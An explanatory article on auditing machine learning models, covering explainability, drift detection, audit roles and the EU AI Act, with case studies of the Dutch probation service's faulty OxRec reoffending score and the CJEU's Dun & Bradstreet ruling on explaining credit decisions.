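# Auditing machine learning models: explainability, drift detection and red teaming before deployment

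## What auditors ask about a machine learning model

In an audit of a machine learning model, someone independent of the people who built it examines the model and the controls around it against stated criteria. A control is a procedure for preventing or catching a failure, such as a monthly check of accuracy. Banks use these models to score borrowers, hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse, and software companies sell access to very large ones that write text and code. Auditors examine such models before release, during use, and sometimes after a failure.

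The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* reports that the term "audit" has no settled meaning, and that legislators who write it into a law may mean either a self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. Even a careful self-assessment does not meet the independence part of the definition above.

### Written rules and trained models

A traditional program follows rules that a person wrote. The UK's National Audit Office gives the example of the algorithm that determined A-level exam results in 2020, and says public auditors are used to such programs because they can usually read the rules. In machine learning, a training procedure derives the rules from data, and it is not always clear from the outside what those rules will be.

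Take a bakery chain that wants to know how many loaves a shop should bake tomorrow. A manager could write a rule: 200 loaves, or 280 on Saturdays. A developer could instead collect two years of sales records and fit a model to them. The developer first picks the features, which are the facts about each day that the model takes in. With two features, a simple model looks like this:

loaves = a + b × Saturday + c × temperature

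"Saturday" is 1 on Saturdays and 0 otherwise. The numbers a, b and c are the parameters, which nobody sets in advance. The training procedure looks for the values that bring the formula closest to the recorded sales, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. If a = 230, b = 80 and c = −2, the formula predicts 230 + 80 − 40 = 270 loaves for a Saturday at 20 degrees. Anyone can read this model's three parameters, but a large language model has billions, and an auditor would learn almost nothing from reading them one by one.

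The records that the procedure works from are called training data. The developer holds back other records as test data, to check how well the model predicts sales on days outside the training data. Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the innovation lab of Norway's national audit office, warns in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that performance figures will most likely be inflated if developers build and check a model on the same data. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised the sales of every past day makes no errors on those days but is useless for predicting tomorrow's sales. This problem is called overfitting.

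### The four questions

Since auditors often cannot read the rule itself, they ask about the choices and the evidence around it:

- Which technique did the developers use, and why that one?
- How explainable are the model's outputs?
- Would the metrics and thresholds that the owner watches catch drift or odd behaviour?
- What did red teaming find before release?

Beckstrom wants developers to give a well-argued reason for their choice of technique, particularly if the model is hard to explain, and suggests training and testing it against other models. Suppose the three-parameter formula misses sales by 9% on the test data and a neural network with a million parameters misses by 8.8%. A developer who chooses the network then has to justify using a model that is harder to explain for a 0.2-point improvement. One reason such choices go wrong, according to the National Audit Office, is that developers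 often optimise one numeric measure of performance and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. The people who will own the model usually do not build it, and may never have told the developers what they needed.

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and usable account of why a model produced an output. An interpretable model is simple enough that its own structure serves as the explanation. For more complicated models, developers tend to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes afterwards. A printout of a million parameters is true but helps no one, while a post-hoc explanation may be easy to follow but wrong. One way to check an explanation is to change the feature it names as decisive and see whether the output changes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview notes that if people don't know why a system reached a decision, they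 may find it difficult to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone applying for a job or a public benefit.

A metric is a number that tracks the model's performance, and a threshold is the value at which someone must act. Auditors look at the metrics, the thresholds and who has to act.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. It matters most for large language models, because they accept almost any text as input. Their developers often publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards at release. A finding of "no serious problems" means little unless the reader knows what the testers tried, how long they had, and whether anyone tested again after the fixes.

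### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change after development, and it comes in three kinds that call for different checks.

Input drift means the model receives different cases from those it was trained on. For the bakery, this could be a summer hotter than any in its records. Concept drift means the same inputs now go with different outcomes. For example, a rival opens across the street, and the bakery now sells 190 loaves on the kind of Saturday when it used to sell 270. Behaviour drift is a change in the model itself. The bakery rents its forecasting software, the supplier installs a new version overnight, and the forecast for an identical Saturday jumps from 270 to 310 although nothing has changed in the shop.

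Here x stands for the features, y for the outcome and f for the model. Input drift is a change in P(x), how often each kind of case turns up. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the chance of each outcome given the features. Behaviour drift is a change in f(x) while x stays the same.

An owner can detect input drift the same day, using only the inputs. Detecting concept drift also requires outcomes, which the bakery has by closing time, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. To detect behaviour drift, the owner can regularly run the model on a fixed set of inputs.

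Input drift may be harmless, but it can raise the error even if the customers' habits and the software stay the same. Suppose the forecast misses by 5% on ordinary days and by 20% on very hot ones. When one day in twenty is very hot, the average error is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 5.75%. If that rises to one day in four, the average error becomes 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 8.75%.

Models that keep learning from their own results are harder to monitor. Suppose a bakery bakes as many loaves as its model forecasts it will sell. If the forecast is too low, the bakery sells out, and the model then trains on a sales figure that understates demand, which lowers later forecasts. The accuracy metric looks perfect throughout, because the model forecast 200 loaves and the bakery sold 200.

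### Who does the checking

The developer builds the model and tests it first. A validator then tests whether the model performs as intended for its actual use, usually before deployment and again at intervals. In US banks, supervisory guidance has shaped this role. An internal auditor works for the same organisation but outside the development and validation teams. An external auditor comes from another organisation, such as an audit firm, a research group or a national audit office. A regulator enforces legal requirements and can usually compel answers.

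Roughly, an auditor asks whether the organisation has good grounds for saying that its model is good enough. This includes checking the work of the validator, who assesses the model itself.

Internal auditors can see training data and intermediate versions of a model that are usually closed to outsiders, but they face a conflict of interest because the organisation may have reasons to go ahead with a flawed system (Tech Brew, 2020). *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits, and that outsiders do not regard them as independent. External audits help with that, but the same paper notes that if they start only after deployment, harmful effects may already have spread. The DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, suggests in *Algorithmic audit* that regulators might approve third-party auditors, secure their access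 to systems, and make sure that someone acts when an audit identifies harm.

These roles are less clear when an organisation buys a model, because the developer is then another company and the buyer's internal auditor may have no right to see the code. The National Audit Office also warns that public bodies without their own expertise may take on a supplier's model without understanding how to maintain it or keep it within the law.

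### How an audit reaches a finding

A finding has four parts: a criterion, evidence, a gap between the two, and a consequence. Suppose the bakery's policy requires head office to review the forecasts after any week in which the average error passes 10%. That policy is the criterion. The auditor's evidence is 26 weeks of logs, which show six weeks above 10%, and minutes for only two reviews. The gap is four missing reviews. The consequence is that head office kept using the forecasts after large errors without reviewing them.

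This control is reasonably designed but does not work in practice. A control can also be carried out reliably and still be badly designed. Suppose 40 of the chain's 41 shops have an average error of 6% and the other has an error of 40%. The average across the chain is (40 × 6 + 40) / 41, or about 6.8%. Staff could calculate that figure on time every week for years and never notice the bad shop.

An auditor tests the design of a procedure by asking whether it would catch the failure if everyone followed it exactly. To test whether it works in practice, the auditor samples occasions when someone should have followed it and looks for evidence that they did. The strongest test is reperformance, in which the auditor recalculates a result instead of relying on the owner's documents.

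If the bakery had never set a threshold, the auditor would report a missing threshold instead of a breach, and would need some outside criterion for saying that the bakery should have set one.

### Levels of access

An auditor who has only documents can judge the design of the controls, read the stated reasons for choosing a technique, and see what the red team reported, but cannot confirm that the documents are accurate. The documents may also lack detail. Verma and colleagues report that developers often treat recording how they made their training and test data as optional and time-consuming.

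An auditor who can query the model, sending inputs and observing outputs, can compare results for two applicants who differ in a single feature, rerun old inputs to check for drift in behaviour, or attempt attacks. If the auditor draws n inputs at random from real use and sees no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 queries without a failure imply a rate below roughly 1%. This bound does not apply to inputs unlike the sample, and it does not rule out a failure that only one unusual phrase triggers. Queries also cannot establish whether the developer's test data leaked into the training data.

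With code, data and parameters, the auditor can check for that leak directly, recompute the published accuracy, retrain the model, and try a simpler one on the same data. To measure accuracy in current use, the auditor also needs records of what happened to the cases the model scored. Even this much access does not make a large model explainable. Verma and colleagues distinguish explainability from auditability, which they define as a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent evaluation. They say auditability depends on things like logs, documentation and traceable data, whether or not anyone can explain the outputs.

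How much technical skill an auditor needs depends on the level of the audit. The National Audit Office expects auditors to understand common coding languages and the basics of cloud services. Beckstrom thinks highly specialised knowledge is not always necessary, and recommends plain questions such as whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the model once the consultants leave. Both views seem partly right, because auditors can answer the plain questions from documents, but reperformance requires someone who can run the code.

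### Guidance and the EU AI Act

The criteria can come from an organisation's own policies, professional guidance or law. For public auditors, a main text is the white paper by the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. The AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020) entry dates it to 24 November 2020. The white paper draws on the offices' experience with ordinary software audits and on pilot audits of machine learning, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* page of the Bundesrechnungshof, the German audit office, and it includes a catalogue of audit questions. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office published an accountability framework in 2021 that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, has its own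 AI auditing framework. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Organisations can be certified against it, but the certificate applies to their management of AI systems, not to the accuracy of a particular model.

The European Union's AI Act turns parts of the four questions into legal duties. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Under the act, the provider is the company that supplies a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

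The current transparency text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions for deployers must state the system's expected accuracy, the metrics behind it, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. People affected by a decision have a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it, according to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024).

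According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Providers of systems that go on learning must also deal with feedback loops. The article sets no figure for accuracy, so auditors will often judge a system against the level its provider declared. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

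*Article 72*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to monitor systems after sale by collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime under a written plan, but it doesn't set thresholds either.

Most of this does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the core high-risk rules. Together with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it gives these dates:

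| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins for the rules already in application |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Transparency and accuracy duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
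| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The amendment left the starting date of the monitoring article at August 2026. But that article covers only high-risk systems and is meant to check compliance with requirements that start in December 2027 at the earliest, so it has little practical effect before then. Since August 2025, *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (risks from the most capable models that could spread widely) to conduct and document adversarial testing.

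Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities must still comply by 2030. A private lender could therefore keep an old, unaltered scoring model outside the act, even though such models are the most exposed to input and concept drift.

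The act also leaves much of the checking to providers. Notified bodies are the outside organisations that may certify compliance, and the European Union's new list of categories for them covers only biometric systems among the stand-alone high-risk ones. The Commission's AI Office has strong powers over a narrower group: systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (with some exceptions), and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can order access and explanations, inspect premises, copy records and appoint independent auditors.

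## The Dutch reoffending score: recomputing a model in use

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch central government spends money and runs its affairs, has included algorithms in its annual audits since 2022. Its staff work from a framework that the court developed in 2021, with norms on governance, privacy, data and model, and general IT controls such as who has access to a system. Two of them, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, describe how they reach an opinion:

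1. The auditors rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, using documents and interviews.
2. They set the residual risk, which is the risk left over after the controls, at low, medium or high. An ineffective control makes it high, but the auditors may lower it if the context or some other measure justifies that.
3. They conclude whether the use of the algorithm complies with the framework.
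4. If it does not comply, they decide how serious a finding to report to the minister.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Those three match traffic fines to number plates, decide whether someone is medically fit to drive, and check benefit payments. The police did not check their crime forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, and it had outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The court deliberately looked for algorithms with a large impact and a high risk, so three in nine is not an estimate for the whole Dutch government.

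A newer case is iTrechter, software that the Dutch police use to analyse data from number-plate cameras and other sensors. For its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (May 2026), the Algemene Rekenkamer checked whether the police limit 48 risks. iTrechter contains profiles of behaviour that the police associate with types of crime, and it produces a hit when a passing vehicle matches a profile. Officers in the motorway team then decide from experience which hits to follow up. They need to see further suspicious behaviour before they can use police powers.

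The auditors judged that the police control most of the risks well or partly. A public prosecutor must approve every profile, and no profile may run longer than a year. The police had not carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires. But they must justify each profile in writing, and the auditors accepted that this and the prosecutor's approval reduce the risk of direct discrimination.

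They also found that the police do not track what hits from the motorway team's profiles lead to. The court notes that this is not the general practice in the police. Suppose a profile gives 1,000 hits in a year, officers stop 100 of those vehicles, and 20 stops turn up something illegal. The follow-up rate is then 10% and the success rate 20%. The police cannot calculate either figure for this team, so nobody can say whether the profiles work better than stopping cars at random, even after an audit that rated 48 risks, most of them favourably.

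### How OxRec calculates a risk

The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, including how likely someone is to reoffend. Since 2018 their staff have used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, for part of that estimate, and in 2023 and 2024 they ran it about 43,500 times a year. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined this use in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published on 12 February 2026. Its inspectors read documents, interviewed people, read the source code and recomputed the results.

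The service chose OxRec partly because scientists had developed it internationally and tested it on Dutch data. Researchers at Oxford University trained it in 2016 on the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, all released by the end of 2009. They used Cox regression, a statistical technique from the 1970s for estimating the time until an event, in this case a new offence.

Training gives each characteristic a parameter. To make a prediction, the software adds up the parameters that apply to a person, and the sum is the person's score. The usual Cox formula then turns the score into a risk:

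risk by time t = 1 − S(t)^exp(score)

S(t) is the share of people with a score of zero who have not reoffended by time t. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to the score and being a woman subtracts 1.364. Suppose that 80% of people with a score of zero commit no violent offence within two years, so their risk is 20%. For a man who misuses drugs and otherwise has a score of zero, exp(0.4117) is 1.51, and the risk is 1 − 0.8^1.51, or about 29%. For a woman who misuses drugs, the score is −0.952, exp(−0.952) is 0.386, and the risk is about 8%. (The 80% is invented, and the example ignores the Dutch adjustment described below.)

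The Dutch version uses thirteen characteristics, including age, sex, length of detention, earlier violence, education, work, income, a neighbourhood score and alcohol misuse. Staff see percentage risks for one and two years, plus a risk category. For general reoffending, meaning any new offence, a risk below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and above 50% is high. For violent reoffending, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%.

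The model is about as interpretable as a trained model can be. The developers published its parameters and formulas, and each characteristic either raises or lowers the risk. Anyone with a calculator can therefore work out which characteristics led to a prediction, without needing a post-hoc explanation.

### Why recalibrating is not retraining

Before adopting OxRec, the probation service asked the tool's developers to test it on 15,401 people in the Netherlands, using data from 2011 and 2012.

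One measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose two people who reoffended had predicted risks of 60% and 35%, and three who did not had 50%, 30% and 20%. Pairing each person who reoffended with each who did not gives six pairs. The person who reoffended has the higher risk in five of them (the exception is 35% against 50%), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

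The other is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% will reoffend. If only 10 do, the model overstates their risk, even if it ranks them well from lowest to highest risk.

According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, OxRec had an AUC of 0.75 in the Swedish study and 0.68 in the Dutch one, which the inspectors' scale rates as "fair" and "limited" respectively. An AUC of 0.68 means that if you randomly pick one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the model gives the reoffender the higher risk score about 68% of the time. The model was also poorly calibrated, as it substantially overestimated how many people in the Dutch study would reoffend.

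The developers responded by recalibrating the model. According to the inspectors, they multiplied everyone's prediction by the same constant so that the average prediction matched the observed average. They left the Swedish parameters unchanged.

Recalibration cannot improve the AUC. Halving every risk in the example above leaves the five people in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.83. Recalibration also doesn't correct the predictions for particular groups. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 20% for people with jobs and 60% for people without, in two groups of equal size, while the true Dutch figures are 20% and 40%. The average prediction is 40% and the true average is 30%, so recalibration multiplies every prediction by 0.75, giving 15% and 45%. The average is now right, but both groups' predictions are wrong, including the one that was right before. Retraining would estimate a new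 parameter for work from Dutch data and could get both right.

Such mismatches could be expected because the Swedish data covered only prisoners, while Dutch staff also use OxRec for suspects and for convicted people who never went to prison. The Dutch group in the validation data also had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish one, yet reoffended less.

Eleven of the thirteen characteristics also had different definitions from those in the original study. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after one's children, so a parent at home with children gets a parameter estimated from Swedes in paid work. The validation researchers thought the changed definitions and the differences between the populations may both have contributed to the weaker result.

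The service could have retrained the model at the time of the validation, or later using the data it had collected since 2018, but it did neither.

### Three faults in the software

The validation tested the developers' formula on research data but did not test the separate software that probation officers would use. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found three mistakes in that software.

The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so the software overstated the risk for people who had not been in detention and understated it for people who had.

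They had also classified prisoners who spent less than six months in detention as non-prisoners. This error alone would have given those people the wrong formula, but the swap cancelled it out, because the software applied the prisoners' formula to anyone classified as a non-prisoner.

Finally, the parameter for drug misuse was wrong. For general reoffending, the published value is 0.571, and the software had 0.512. The difference is small for most people, but it can change someone's risk category. If a person's other characteristics give a risk of 33%, again leaving aside the Dutch adjustment, drug misuse raises it to 50.8% (high) with the published parameter and to 48.7% (medium) with the one in the software.

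The inspectors used the version control system (which records every change to the code), the code and the functional design to establish that all three faults had been there since 2018.

Repairing only one of two faults that cancel each other out can introduce a new error. If a programmer corrects the swap but not the classification, prisoners with short sentences will get the wrong formula for the first time. The service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary's letter to parliament. He mentions "some" adjustments but doesn't list the others, so it is unclear whether the service also corrected the classification. He also promised a full check of the software before anyone uses OxRec again.

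### The two missing characteristics

The original model had fifteen characteristics. The Dutch version leaves out migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis.

Migration background was left out because using it would have meant treating people differently by ethnicity, contrary to the first article of the Dutch constitution. The model still had a parameter for it, so the developers gave everyone 30.75% of that parameter, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background. If the parameter is b, a person with a migration background gets 0.69b less than in the original model, and a person without one gets 0.31b more. The result may be roughly right for the average of a group, but it differs from the original prediction for every individual, which is one reason the inspectors could write that OxRec had never been applied correctly.

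The researchers had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the software treats everyone as if they had no such illness, and staff cannot enter it. The original model gives people with psychosis a higher risk, so the Dutch version underestimates their risk.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid points out that training sets all the parameters together, each one corrected for the others. Removing one characteristic changes the best values for the rest, so the proper way to remove it is to retrain the model without it.

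Removing migration background also did not settle whether OxRec discriminates. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in some neighbourhoods. The service answered that OxRec does not ask about ethnicity, and that the neighbourhood score changes the result by only 0 to 2% on average. But under the criteria of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an organisation may use a likely stand-in for race or nationality only under strict conditions, one of which is that it substantially improves the model. A characteristic with so little effect is very unlikely to meet that condition. The institute also classes income as a likely stand-in, and nobody had tested how OxRec performs without income and the neighbourhood score.

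### Recomputing 2.9 million cases

To measure how much the faults mattered, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid built a dataset of every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million in all. For each one, the inspectors calculated the risk twice. One calculation used the published parameters and formulas, including the Dutch recalibration. The other copied the service's software, with its swapped formulas, incorrect parameters and missing characteristics. Then they compared the categories:

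| Category given by the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the published model | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

This is reperformance. The inspectors needed only the published model and the service's code, so they could recompute the score without anyone's personal file and without waiting two years to see who reoffended.

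The percentages behind the categories differ more often than the categories do. For general reoffending, the software understated the risk in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. In the others it overstated the risk by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. For violent reoffending, the average errors were about one point. The inspectors explain that the swap caused smaller errors here because prisoners and non-prisoners differ less in violent reoffending.

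For two reasons, the table does not show that OxRec was right about 78.8% of people.

The table compares two versions of a formula. "Same" means that the software and the published model put a combination in the same category, which may still be wrong for a given person. The published model had an AUC of only 0.68 in the Netherlands, so even a perfect copy would rank many people wrongly. The comparison also excludes the effects of the changed definitions and the age of the data. For example, both calculations count a parent at home as employed, so comparing them can't reveal any error this causes.

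The share of combinations put in the wrong category can also differ from the share of people. In a full set of combinations, every yes-or-no characteristic is "yes" half the time, so half the combinations describe women and half describe someone with a severe mental illness. The people that probation officers see are a very different mix. Suppose the software chose the wrong category for 40% of combinations with a severe mental illness and 2% of the rest. The simulated error rate would be 21%. But if only 5% of real clients had such an illness, the share of real people in the wrong category would be 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2%, or 3.9%. With other invented numbers, the true share could be above 21%. The inspectors call their figure an estimate and say that they did not investigate in which actual cases the category was wrong.

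The simulation measures the combined effect of the software faults and the two missing characteristics, one of which the service left out for constitutional reasons. Some of the 21% is therefore a difference from a model that the service could not lawfully have used, but the state secretary's letter attributes the whole figure to implementation faults. The published results do not show how much of the difference would disappear if only the code were corrected.

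The service could probably get a better estimate by running the stored inputs from real cases, if it kept them, through the software with and without the swap and the wrong drug parameter. That would show how many people got a different category because of those faults. It would not work for severe mental illness, because staff could not record it.

### Where "a quarter" comes from

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), states that the risk was incorrectly assessed in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". That figure does not appear in the full report, which gives 21% for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending.

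The press office may have counted cases in which at least one of the two categories was wrong. Given the table's figures, that share must be between 21% (if every wrong violent category fell on a combination whose general category was also wrong) and 27% (if none did), which fits "about a quarter". If the two kinds of error were independent, it would be 1 − 0.788 × 0.942, or 25.8%, but they probably are not, since the same faults cause both. Someone may instead have rounded 21% up. The inspectorate has not published an explanation.

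The word "recommendations" is a bigger problem than the rounding. The simulation contains only combinations of inputs, and the inspectors did not examine how OxRec affected the advice that officers gave. A member of parliament soon asked about errors in "around a quarter" of cases, and the new state secretary, Van Bruggen, replied with the 21% and 6% (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*).

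### Why the faults lasted seven years

The service's computers were not running the published OxRec model. Anyone who used the published parameters to explain a score would have given a clear, plausible account of a different calculation. OxRec met nearly all the usual demands for transparency, but this did not help because of the mismatch. The published model was simple, and the service disclosed its use of OxRec on every advisory report.

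A tester could have found the swap without advanced skills by inventing two people, one with a two-year sentence and one who had never been in detention. Risks worked out by hand from the published formulas would not have matched the software's results for the same answers. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the service did not have enough software tests to detect the faults.

Monitoring against real outcomes might also have caught them, depending on the metric. If the two formulas differ only in their baseline, the S(t) in the formula above, then swapping them barely changes the order of people within each group, so an AUC calculated separately for longer-term prisoners would have looked normal. A calibration check would have shown the problem, because these prisoners would have reoffended more often than predicted. The service calculated neither metric. It had no plans to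 revalidate the model and no drift threshold that would have obliged someone to act, and no single person or committee was responsible for maintaining the model.

That left the probation officers. They were supposed to compare OxRec's result with their own judgement, and in 2020 a minister described the tool to the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, as an aid that helps officers look critically at their own assessment. But the inspectors found several reasons why officers would be unlikely to catch an error in the tool:

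- The software did not show them the parameters, so they could not see which characteristics had produced a high risk.
- They saw the OxRec result immediately before the software asked for their own final judgement, and they had to give reasons if they departed from it.
- A training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.
- They often never found out whether a person reoffended.

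In 2023 and 2024, the officers' final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. This does not prove that they copied it, because two sound assessments of the same person should often agree, and nobody knows what the officers would have concluded without the tool. Of the five officers whom the inspectors interviewed, some said OxRec counted as much as their own estimate and could be decisive in cases of doubt, while others said they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from OxRec's. The inspectors also found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec estimate.

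The same investigation covered three other scores, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors found no faults in the code for the individual scores, but the service had never validated any of them itself. Other researchers had tested one, the STATIC-99R, on Dutch data from 1995 to 2002 and found an AUC of 0.74, but they did not check its calibration. "High" starts at a risk of 19.6% on the STATIC-99R, against 50% for general reoffending in OxRec. Officers see only the word, and a judge may read "high risk" in two reports where the probabilities are very different.

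### The pause

The inspectors told the service's management about their first findings in July 2025. The service began improvements, including repairing the swap that autumn, but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. When asked why it had not stopped earlier, Van Bruggen said that a pause affects the daily work of many officers and that new working arrangements took time to prepare.

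This has some merit. The inspectors thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the service could not repair it quickly, but they had not studied how a suspension would affect the service's work. The Netherlands Court of Audit had warned in 2022 that switching off an algorithm has its own risks. Still, the service used the model for about seven months after learning that it had serious faults. At 43,500 uses a year, that is roughly 25,000 assessments, though the repair of the swap will have improved the later ones.

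Officers now assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire and their own judgement, backed by measures such as a check by a second person. Van Bruggen also told parliament that it is impossible to tell whether the faults led to different advice, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement afterwards. That seems right about the advice, but it is not a reason to leave the old scores unchecked, since recalculating them does not require reconstructing anyone's judgement.

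The service wants to use OxRec again once it has made all the improvements. The government expected to update parliament in autumn 2026, but there appears to have been no decision on reuse by early December.

### Is OxRec artificial intelligence?

The probation service told the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid that OxRec is not an AI system, because it does not keep learning while in use. It had therefore taken no steps to comply with the EU's AI Act. The inspectors disagree. Under the act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. It must infer from its input how to generate output, and the inspectors argue that OxRec does, because its developers derived the parameters from labelled data on Swedish prisoners. In their view, it is a high-risk system that must meet most of the requirements by August 2030.

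Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree that continuous learning is not required, but are less sure about the rest. They consider two arguments for leaving OxRec outside the act. The first is that the European Commission's guidelines exempt very simple prediction systems, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They do not think this exemption covers OxRec, because no such rule of thumb could reproduce its results.

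They take the other argument, that OxRec is ordinary statistics, more seriously. In Cox regression, people decide beforehand which characteristics go into the model and how they combine, and the algorithm only estimates the weights. A neural network can learn from the data that, say, young people with many convictions form a separate group. But computer scientists routinely call equally simple methods machine learning, including one that is common in spam filters. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that there is no difference in principle between statistics and machine learning. They think that both the inspectors' broad reading and a narrower one are defensible, and that the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

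Both readings have awkward consequences. The broad one could bring much of the everyday statistics used in schools, banks and hospitals within the definition of AI, although not all of it would count as high-risk. The narrow one would exclude scores that can affect a person's liberty, in a field the act explicitly lists as high-risk. According to Bijlsma and colleagues, the inspectors' own line is also hard to defend. The inspectors say the three scores for sexual offences are not AI because people devised their rules, but those rules also come from statistical research.

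If OxRec is an AI system, its legality depends on the officers' role in the assessment. The act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them. The inspectors place OxRec outside the ban because an officer makes the final assessment, but they also doubt that officers judge independently of the tool.

Whatever the answer, EU privacy law already required the service to have a data protection assessment for a profiling algorithm like OxRec, and the service did not have one.

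## Credit scoring: can the reasons for a refusal be explained?

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had rated her as not creditworthy. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at that rating, and the dispute lasted for years. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, sets out what someone in her position can demand under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

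Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a score, with a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough. The score also suggested that she had very good credit standing, which is hard to square with a refusal over €10 a month. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the court's decision, nevertheless decided that the company had told her enough. She sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert listed:

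- the personal data about her that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value
- a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

### The European right to an explanation

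The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A model's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that the Vienna judges could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, such as "with no missed payments, you would have been accepted".

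The word "actually" is important to an auditor. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to the customer, the company has to explain the difference. OxRec's published formula was simple, but it would have failed this test because the probation service's software calculated something else.

A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. If it believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this.

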